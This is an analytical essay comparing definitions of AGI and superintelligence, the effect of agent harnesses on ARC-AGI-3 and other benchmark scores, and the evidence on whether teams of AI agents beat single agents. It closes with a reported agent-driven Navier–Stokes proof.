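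These levels measure different things. "Reasoner" describes cognitive depth, "Agent" describes how the system is connected to the world, which is partly architecture, and "Organisation" describes how much work the system replaces. A payroll office seldom invents anything, so a system could reach the fifth level for that office without reaching the fourth. The top of this AGI scale also goes beyond the usual comparison with one person, because no single employee does the work of a whole organisation. The wording does not specify whether one model or ten thousand agents would do that work.

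Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a population much more explicitly in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and might involve several interacting models. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can do unrelated jobs or collaborate as people would, perhaps with some groups trained to specialise. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

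This definition includes all of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, with Nobel-level ability as quality, faster thinking as speed and millions of copies as a collective. A million copies could do as much thinking in a day as 10 million people if they ran at 10 times human speed, or as much as 100 million people at 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats the definition and asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

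Amodei wants both ability and numbers because of how he thinks biology advances. He thinks that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive most of the field's progress, and that a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. He infers that skill matters more than luck, which suggests that a million mediocre copies of a model would not be enough. He also thinks many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of very able copies could pursue them at once.

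One milestone in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress from April 2025, is the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define it as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would therefore run 6,000 agents. If the agents could divide the work perfectly, they would do as much as 180,000 copies of its best engineer.

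They could not divide it perfectly, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast by the group behind the scenario, allows for that. There, the benefit of extra coders grows roughly with the square root of their number, so having a hundred times as many coders helps about as much as making the original coders ten times faster. By the same rule, the 30-fold increase in numbers helps only about as much as a 5.5-fold increase in speed. The exact rule is a modelling choice, but it shows why a definition needs to state numbers and speed separately.

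The later forecast also changes the milestones. An "automated coder" has to replace a company's whole coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power, but it no longer has to be 30 times as numerous or as fast. AI Futures Project made a similar change to its milestone for an AI researcher, with a limit of 1%. The number of copies still matters under such a limit, because a company can run more copies of a model that uses less computing power, but the company can choose between a few agents that each use a lot and many that each use little.

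At the top of the scale, however, AI Futures Project defines superintelligence by quality. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between an ASI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. For the corresponding milestone in AI research, the project measures the gap in standard deviations of researchers' ability. If the best researcher were 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to be 9 above it. Under the usual bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good, so a test could not compare the AI with anyone at that level. In its forecast, the project instead imagines researchers drawn from endless parallel Earths.

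### AGI as one person, ASI as more than a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median person, while their ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. This ASI may itself consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They chose such a high threshold for ASI partly to avoid distinguishing precisely between individuals and collectives.

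To make the bar concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. An ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010, because with newer tools they might build an ASI and give it the problem. Ngo's year-long effort by all of humanity does not have this restriction.

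On Ngo's scale, this ASI would be roughly a (10 years, tens of thousands)-AGI. In ten years, 30,000 experts would do 300,000 person-years of work, whereas 8 billion people would do 8 billion in one year, nearly 27,000 times as much. But the experts have ten years to run experiments that depend on one another, and some series of experiments cannot fit into one year however many people help. A system that beat one of these groups would not necessarily beat the other.

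More people do not always make a better team, so Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with the best result a large group could achieve, whether from an ideally sized team or one brilliant member. They also considered defining ASI as a system that performs almost as well alone as it does with help from a large group of people. They rejected this definition partly because it could set a much higher standard, and partly because readers might conclude that people had become obsolete, even though someone would still have to direct the system towards useful work.

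Because the comparison changes between the two levels, a group of AGIs could become an ASI even if no member improved. Genewein and colleagues concede that running more copies "would not increase an individual model's intelligence", but they think the copies might form organisations that are collectively much more intelligent. They write that if millions or billions of AGIs each ran many times faster than a person, it would be hard to deny that the step to ASI had taken place. Someone who tested only one copy might see no change while the whole system became an ASI.

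This route from AGI to ASI has a gap, because an AGI need only match the median person on most tasks, while an ASI must beat experts. A hundred thousand average mathematicians might not find a proof that one exceptional mathematician could, however well they divided the work. Genewein and colleagues note that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, which narrows the gap. The gap would remain wherever the AGI was only average and the problem needed one very good idea. They accept that the main uncertainty is which kinds of task groups can do, not whether a group can ever be superhuman.

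### Four routes to superintelligence, one of them through groups

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI:

1. **Scaling.** Developers use more computing power and data to build larger models, let each model reason for longer or run more copies. This is the only pathway with enough past data to support numerical forecasts.
2. **New kinds of algorithm.** Researchers replace today's method of training large networks, for example with one that learns from far less data. Such breakthroughs are nearly impossible to predict.
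3. **Groups of agents.** Many AGIs coordinate and solve problems that none of them could solve alone.
4. **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

All four could advance at once, and progress on one could help the others. Cheaper computing, for instance, makes both larger models and more agents affordable.

For the third pathway, Genewein and colleagues consider both central direction and markets. They imagine an automated corporation whose AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Human managers cannot do this, so large companies need layers of middle management, which AI organisations might avoid. In a market, prices and incentives would coordinate the agents. They do not argue that either arrangement is better in general, because each may suit different situations.

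Genewein and colleagues think human groups become more intelligent mainly because people work in parallel and bring different skills. Today's AI groups often gain from working in parallel but gain less from different skills, since many "specialists" are the same general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical copies can produce more than the benefits of working in parallel. Their third pathway therefore depends on the same unresolved question as the critics' claim that a network of agents can be more intelligent than its members.

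Groups also appear in the fourth pathway. AI can improve by redesigning its own code, by producing useful knowledge and data for later systems, or by dividing labour more efficiently and using the freed resources for further specialists. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the last of these with Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting for food, even with every physics book available at the time. He had time for physics because other people specialised in other work. Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this kind of improvement will matter much for AI, which needs no food but does need computing power.

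They also suggest that groups might get past a hypothesized limit on single models called the abstraction barrier. According to this hypothesis, an AI trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a modern model trained only on texts from before Newton could reach general relativity. If the hypothesis is true, individual systems might stop near human level while groups continued to improve. But a million copies trained on the same old texts would all lack the same concepts, so the group would need something besides more copies, such as experiments.

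### How much of the criticism the reply answers

The reply refutes the claim that superintelligence has to be one mind. Bostrom, Amodei, and Genewein and colleagues all explicitly allow a group, and Ngo's scale does not limit the number of copies. Legg and Hutter's score also allows a group, because it depends only on the rewards that a system's actions earn. A group of agents with one shared inbox and one shared outbox gets the same score as a single model that would give identical answers.

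This reply works less well for the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe. To score a group, an evaluator has to decide who belongs to it and what counts as success. Both are easy to decide for a company that wants a correct quarterly report. In a market, one agent's gain may be another's loss, so there is no single reward to measure. An evaluator could measure the market's total output instead, but that would be a choice about what to value, and other choices would give different results.

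The criticism is also still largely correct about how people use the terms. Morris and colleagues present their levels as "a common language to compare models", although their principles would let them rank a team as well. Brockman and Huang tied the arrival of AGI to the release of one model, GPT-6 Astra. The psychometric score in the earlier table is for GPT-5, not for any organisation that uses it.

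Some definitions of ASI allow groups, but most tests still measure only single models. Genewein and colleagues list two large open challenges in AI testing: measuring how a group's ability grows with computing power, and measuring general ability above the human level. Directly testing for ASI as they define it would require tens of thousands of experts and ten years, and they call such benchmarks completely impractical.

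Even the definitions leave out most of what critics mean by architecture:

| Definition | Ability of each member | Number of copies | Speed | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI | Not stated | Any | Any | Not stated |
| OpenAI's fifth level | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Powerful AI | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Millions | 10 to 100 times human speed | As people would collaborate |
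| Superhuman coder | Equal to the best engineer at any coding task | 30 per human engineer | 30 times the best engineer | Not stated |
| ASI that beats large expert groups | Not stated | One or many | About 10 times the expert group | Not stated |

A definition can reasonably leave out how a system is organised if its purpose is to describe what the system achieves. A government worried about a system that can outthink a whole research field needs to know that it exists, however it is organised. But someone who wants to reproduce the result, prevent it or predict the next one also needs to know what caused it.

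Suppose two AI systems both outperform a finance department of 50 people over a month. One is a single very strong model. The other combines 500 copies of a weaker model with an orchestrator that assigns the work and a set of agents that check every figure against the ledger. Both would have the same place on Ngo's scale for this kind of work. But the second system might fail without its checking agents, while the first doesn't use any. If both systems switched to legal advice, the strong model might adapt easily, but the checking agents would have no ledger to compare a legal argument with.

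A complete Legg and Hutter score would include legal advice and every other computable task, so it would reflect how well each system worked on other tasks. Nobody can calculate that score, and a real test covers only the tasks its designers chose. The full score would also rate each system as a whole, so it would not show whether the 500-copy arrangement would help a different model, or whether one larger model would achieve more with the same computing power. Genewein and colleagues include that last comparison in their research agenda, along with which tasks suit groups and how the answer depends on the way a group is organised.

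## Does a test score belong to the model or to the software around it?

Comparing a better model with a better arrangement is easier when one model is run with two harnesses than when the arrangement is a whole company of agents. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses when OpenAI released it in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

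### Where 62.7% and 99.9% came from

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of the actions it may take. Nobody tells it the rules or how to win, so it has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls this lack of instructions one of the most significant hurdles.

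The score depends on how many actions the agent uses. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An agent scores 100% if it finishes every level in that many actions or fewer. Most people would score lower, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

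Memory matters in such a test because something a player discovers on move 10, such as that touching a blue square opens a door, may be essential on move 200. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. It summarises the conversation when it grows too long, a step called compaction.

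OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When the harness kept Sol's reasoning and compacted older messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

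ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, on games it does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best-known pair of numbers compares maximum effort in one harness with high effort in the other. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little. The adapter runs cost less at every setting.

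The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The table can be read as proof that the harness decided the score, but the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It lets the model keep using what it has already worked out, as a human player does without trying.

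The bottom row complicates this second reading. If "none" switches off private reasoning, the adapter had little of it to preserve, so most of the 61-point gain must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation. The material it kept would still have been the model's own record of play.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra was already good at this and invented a compact shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for the next steps of a plan. Sol had scored 7.8% in the standard harness at maximum effort, so switching to the better model added about 55 points there, and switching to the better harness added another 36. The comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% against 7.8%, attributes the gain from both changes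 to the model. The Next Web admits that it had published that comparison too.

### When people put their own ideas into the harness

Sol's score rose much further in a harness called Schema. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes how Schema makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. Sol reached 95.35% on the public games with no change to its weights. Zeng and colleagues took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. This inflates the total, but reruns alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 13.3%.

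Schema supplies a method as well as a memory, and people designed the method. ARC Prize keeps custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because, The Decoder reports, it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built a system for the task. In a test with Duke University, the people who designed a harness by hand had in effect solved a familiar game themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

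A harness can also let a model run code without giving it a strategy. In one such set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat and another that modelled the moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code. But Astra wrote the solver itself, whereas people had supplied the strategy in the Duke test. A fair way to tell the two cases apart is to try the harness on games its designers have never seen.

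### Whether a notebook counts as memory

Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored GPT-5 against a well-educated adult, use the term "capability contortions" for arrangements that use a strength to hide a weakness. Their main example is the long context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. A user can paste in months of correspondence and the model will seem to remember it, but it has stored nothing, so someone must supply the text again next time.

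Search tools are their other example. A model that looks facts up is less likely to invent them, but its own recall may be as unreliable as before. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* shows how large this hidden weakness was. It gives GPT-5 67% for producing ideas fluently from memory and zero for avoiding invented facts, the same as GPT-4. Hendrycks and colleagues add that searching documents also hides the lack of a lasting memory that grows with experience, and that people who mistake the workaround for the ability will misjudge when AGI arrives.

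*AI-native Memory* (2024) identifies nearly the same problem but reaches the opposite conclusion about where to fix it. It agrees that long contexts and simple document search are not enough, because the model works everything out from scratch each time. It compares the model to a computer's processor, the context to its working memory, and long-term memory to its disk. A computer can store files even though its processor can't. On this view, AGI is the whole system, including a separate memory for each user.

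Customers also use the model and its software together. If an agent that prepares the company's quarterly report looks up the rounding rule in a file, the finance director has no reason to care that the rule isn't in the model's weights. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it recommends tests that match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex.

The two sides would expect different results from a task where notes are a poor substitute for experience. An accountant who has valued a hundred half-finished contracts may have developed judgement she can't write down. An agent with a hundred files about contracts has to find the right file and reason from it. If the agent improves as much as she does over the hundred contracts, the objection is much weaker. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this, because notes need to last for only one game. Astra's 99.9% shows that it can learn within a game when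 the harness preserves its work, but not whether it would know any more a month later.

### The same model under several harnesses

Harnesses also make a large difference in practical work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. When testers moved models from SWE-agent, a harness for software engineering, to HAL's generalist harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Changing the harness lowered each model's score by 34 points, more than the 22-point gap between the models in either harness. The paper cites a smaller spread of up to 11 to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems.

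Some of these gaps reflect how carefully someone connected the harness to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which five harnesses running the same model differed by 27.4 points. One of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a low score from a minimal connection is weak evidence about the harness and no evidence about the model.

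Chance also explains part of the variation in scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o scored between 40% and 66.7% depending on the harness, a difference of four tasks. The noise in a single trial was about two tasks, so the paper presents these figures as estimates, not as a formal test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* tests whether swapping the harness changes a score more than rerunning the same one. It found real effects in particular pairings. With one DeepSeek model, for example, one harness scored 14 points higher than the simple harness mini-SWE-agent. But no harness led consistently, and one that did better with one model could do worse with another.

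In broader comparisons, the model accounts for more of the difference in scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pooled results from many benchmarks and estimated that the range between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the range between the best and worst harnesses. That ratio depends on which models and harnesses are included. Pooling weak and excellent models widens the range between models, so the harness will look more important in a comparison of models with similar ability.

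*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested each of ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. When a score of 0.8 counted as a pass, stronger models depended less on their harness, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across harnesses. When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16. Strong models may be able to do most of a task in any harness but still need the right one to finish it, though ten models is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

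How closely harnesses agree on which models are best also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured this agreement on a scale where 1 would be full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.15 on a test of web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58. Still, someone choosing a model to operate websites should not rely on a ranking from a single harness.

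### Whether training makes the harness unnecessary

A harness that doubles a score today might add nothing to the next model's score. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a reason to expect this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use increasing computing power, above all search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' understanding of a problem. In chess, human ideas of good play helped programs at first but later held them back, and programs that searched enormous numbers of positions overtook those designed around such ideas.

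Step-by-step reasoning followed this course. In 2022 people could improve a model's arithmetic by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models are now trained to do this. ReAct, a method from the same year, used prompts to make a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a web search. Developers later trained models to call tools directly. In the τ-bench comparison, ReAct was the worst harness for all three models. The comparison had only 15 tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with old instructions having become a hindrance, as Brockman said of OpenAI's.

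The ARC tests are a clearer case. ARC Prize (2025) described that year's progress in terms of "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly revises its answer. In its official tests of ARC-AGI-2, the earlier set of static puzzles, ARC Prize gives the model a puzzle and takes its answer, without an agent harness or tools. Any revision therefore has to happen in the model's own reasoning. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% under these conditions in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

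Models have also come to need less help with ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports spring scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%. Adapters still made a large difference to other new models, though. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the adapter raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3% to 100% and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 49.8% to 97.5%.

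Training can even make a model more dependent on its harness. OpenAI trains its models in conversations that retain their reasoning and summarise old material, so a harness without those features runs them in conditions they were not trained for. The next model may manage its memory better and still perform best in the kind of harness it was trained in.

Sutton's argument applies most directly to know-how that people write into a harness, such as a strategy for one game or instructions on how to reason. It applies much less to access and storage, because a model that finished training in the summer can't have learned last night's ledger entries, however much it was trained. A harness that lets a model write and run programs also lets it use more computing power on search, as Sutton recommended.

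*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a late-2026 system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition while running on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in persistent files. Frieder also compressed the model and trained some versions further, and credits the result to many complementary choices.

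### Separating the two effects

A comparison can separate the model's contribution from the harness's if researchers run every model in every harness, several times each. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, shows how to analyse the results. It treats each score as a sum:

score = μ + α_m + β_h + (αβ)_mh + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores, α_m is how far model m's average score across all harnesses is above or below μ, and β_h is the same for harness h across all models. The interaction, (αβ)_mh, is the extra gain or loss when model m runs in harness h, and ε is the variation between repeated runs.

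The interaction is easy to overlook. Suppose two models score as follows:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% |

Switching harness moves each model's score by 20 points and reverses the models' order, but both harnesses average 55%, so β is zero and does not capture the change. *MedicalHarness* measures the harness's influence by squaring the effects, adding them up over the table and calculating the share that involves the harness, either alone or through its interaction with the model. Here the model effects contribute 100 and the interaction 400, so the harness share is 80%. The formula behind the ratio of 5.2 in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* has no interaction term, so it would treat a harness that helps one model and hurts another as having no effect, and count the differences as unexplained error.

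The same calculation on the December scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon gives a harness share of about 92%. That figure describes two leading models released about a month apart, each with its own company's adapter. Adding GPT-5.5 would probably raise the model's share a great deal, so a report that gives such a percentage should state which models and harnesses it compared. It should also include repeated runs, because without them the calculation counts random variation as interaction between model and harness.

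*Agent Evaluation Reliability* advises researchers to report how much their conclusions change across harnesses, and not to credit the model with an advantage that appears in only one harness. Researchers testing how well a finished product works can treat the harness as part of the product. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them. *Harness-Bench* chooses the best harness for each model on some tasks and measures the gain on others, which guards against a harness that suits only the tasks its designers saw.

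Cost is the main obstacle. At the prices ARC Prize lists, its single runs of Astra at six settings in two harnesses cost about $359,000. Testing ten models three times in each of seven harnesses would take 210 runs, or about $3.6 million if each run cost as little as Astra's cheapest run.

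## Do more agents add ability or only speed?

A harness can also start many agents on one problem. The simplest way needs no communication between them: run the model a hundred times and keep any answer that passes a check. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

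1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Extra attempts don't help if the chance per attempt is zero.

A small chance of success is hard to tell from no chance. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts will usually all fail, and an examiner would record the same zero as for a problem the model could never solve. Yet 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a solution. Tests that allow one or a few attempts per problem miss this difference.

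The formula depends on the number of attempts, however many agents make them. One agent that tries 100 times in a row has the same chance of success as 100 agents that try once each, but it takes 100 times as long. So when attempts are independent, the extra computing adds ability, while dividing it among more agents adds only speed. A team has ability of its own only if it beats a single agent that uses the same amount of computing on repeated attempts.

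### Shared mistakes and imperfect checks

Copies of a model share the same training, so an error learned in training that makes one attempt fail may make them all fail. For example, a model that solves 1% of a set of problems on average may have a 2% chance per attempt on half of them and no chance on the rest, so extra copies would help only with the first half.

| Attempts per problem | Solved, if the chance is 1% on every problem | Solved, if it is 2% on half and zero on the rest |
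|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The columns hardly differ at ten attempts, so a company that extrapolated from ten agents to a thousand could expect twice what it would get. Once the right-hand column levels off, more copies don't help. A different model, a new tool or new information might still help, by giving some agents a chance at problems the others can't solve.

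The formula also depends on someone being able to recognise a right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. If 1% of the answers are right, about half of those it accepts are wrong, and further attempts don't change that proportion. Harder problems need better checkers, because if only one answer in 10,000 is right, the same checker accepts about a hundred wrong answers for every right one.

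Mathematics has an unusually good way to check work. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, so a team of agents can generate a huge number of bad arguments without much risk of accepting one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. No comparable check exists for the value of a half-finished contract. Another agent can review the valuation, but if it runs on the same model, it may make the same mistake about the accounting rules.

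### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Agents that communicate can also divide a task and correct one another. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured whether the benefits outweigh the overhead. They are a different group from the researchers who amplified the dialogue inside one model. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and work in a computer terminal.

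The researchers compared four kinds of team with a single agent. Independent agents worked in isolation, and the system combined their outputs at the end. In centralised teams, all the work passed through an orchestrator. Decentralised agents exchanged messages as equals, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and messages between members. The researchers gave every arrangement the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing to use than an agent working alone.

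| Task | Team | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds | −39% to −70.0%, with independent agents worst |

These are relative changes. If a single agent solved 40% of the tasks, a gain of 80.8% would raise that to 72% and a loss of 70% would cut it to 12%.

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In planning, however, each step changes what the next one can achieve, so agents working in parallel soon make plans for different situations. A single agent has its whole history in one place, while a team has to compress its history into messages and loses some of it, which Kim and colleagues call a coordination tax. Teams also did worse on tasks that involve many tools, because each agent's share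 of the budget was too small to use the tools well.

Working in teams also multiplied agents' errors, by 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. The centralised figure was lower because the orchestrator caught some errors before combining the results. Both figures cover errors in intermediate steps, not wrong final answers, so a centralised team could multiply errors and still achieve the large gain in finance.

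Extra agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. Arithmetic explains part of this pattern, since an agent that scores 80% can improve its score by at most a quarter. That accounts for shrinking gains but not for losses. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the overhead of coordination, which remains even when there is little left to gain. They call the returns negative in their main text but "diminishing" in their abstract.

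The 45% threshold is best read as a rule of thumb. The statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in performance (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), or 41% with a different measure of the models' capability. It is much better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations the researchers had held back.

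Average scores rose with the capability of the model under all five arrangements, which supports those who emphasise cognitive depth. The critics can point out that rearranging agents on a fixed budget was enough to produce results ranging from +80.8% to −70.0%. But those are the extremes of 260 configurations, and nearly half of that range is below zero.

### What newer models change

Kim and colleagues found that the same arrangements tended to do best on newer AI models that they had not used to build their statistical model. The evidence from 2026 comes from narrower tests.

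Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few members knew the facts that pointed to the right one. Azhar and Warren (2026) report in *Why one AI is better than four* that most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, because the agents failed to combine what they knew. A single agent that had all the evidence was right nearly every time.

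One model, Claude Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85% of runs. Azhar and Warren don't know why, but the result shows that the coordination tax depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that agents already work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and result. They struggle when they have to deal with each other over time as equals.

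Kilo, which sells AI coding tools, describes a different experience from testing GPT-6 Astra before its release. The agents communicated through something like a group chat. Kilo says they did better on hard problems at a lower total cost, because they stopped repeating one another's work and quit once one of them had the answer. That would be a gain in efficiency as well as speed, but Kilo gives no figures and had just released a product for running such teams.

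Other evidence favours the single agent. *The Illusion of the Swarm*, a blog post by lambpetros, describes research by Li at the University of British Columbia that converted multi-agent systems into single agents, each with a set of written skills. The single agents used 53.7% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and produced work of comparable quality. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use several agents where one would do better, and that some spent months building a multi-agent system before discovering that they only needed better prompts.

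### Anthropic's research team of 2025

Anthropic published one of the best-known results in favour of teams. In its 2025 research system, an orchestrator passed parts of a question to several worker agents. According to Glasp's *Agents as Teammates*, this system beat a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests.

The team of agents in that comparison used more tokens than the single agent. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its agents used 15 times as many tokens, but Anthropic was comparing them with an ordinary chat. A single agent also uses more tokens than a chat, so the difference between the team and a single agent was smaller.

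Even a modest difference in budget could have a large effect. If a single agent solved 20% of the questions, a 90.2% gain would take it to 38%. With four times the budget, it could make four attempts at each question, and it would solve 59% if the attempts were independent and someone could check the answers. There is rarely a reliable way to check answers to research questions, so a real agent would gain less. The 90.2% gain shows that the team was better than one run of a single agent, but we don't know whether it was better than several runs.

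### Ten thousand agents on an unsolved problem

Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that they do. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called this by far the most important proof AI had produced, if it survived further scrutiny, and noted that the check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in it.

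OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September researchers started groups of agents on several famous open problems, using an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it doesn't.

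Nearly 100 agents then took roughly 50 hours to solve an easier problem about a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. OpenAI moved agents from the other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. After the groups had explored different approaches, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each and pass them on.

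One group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At that rate, Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million.

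If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done as much work as a single agent would do in about 100 years. Although this is in one sense only a gain in speed, nobody would run one agent for a century, so a large enough gain lets people solve problems that they otherwise couldn't in practice.

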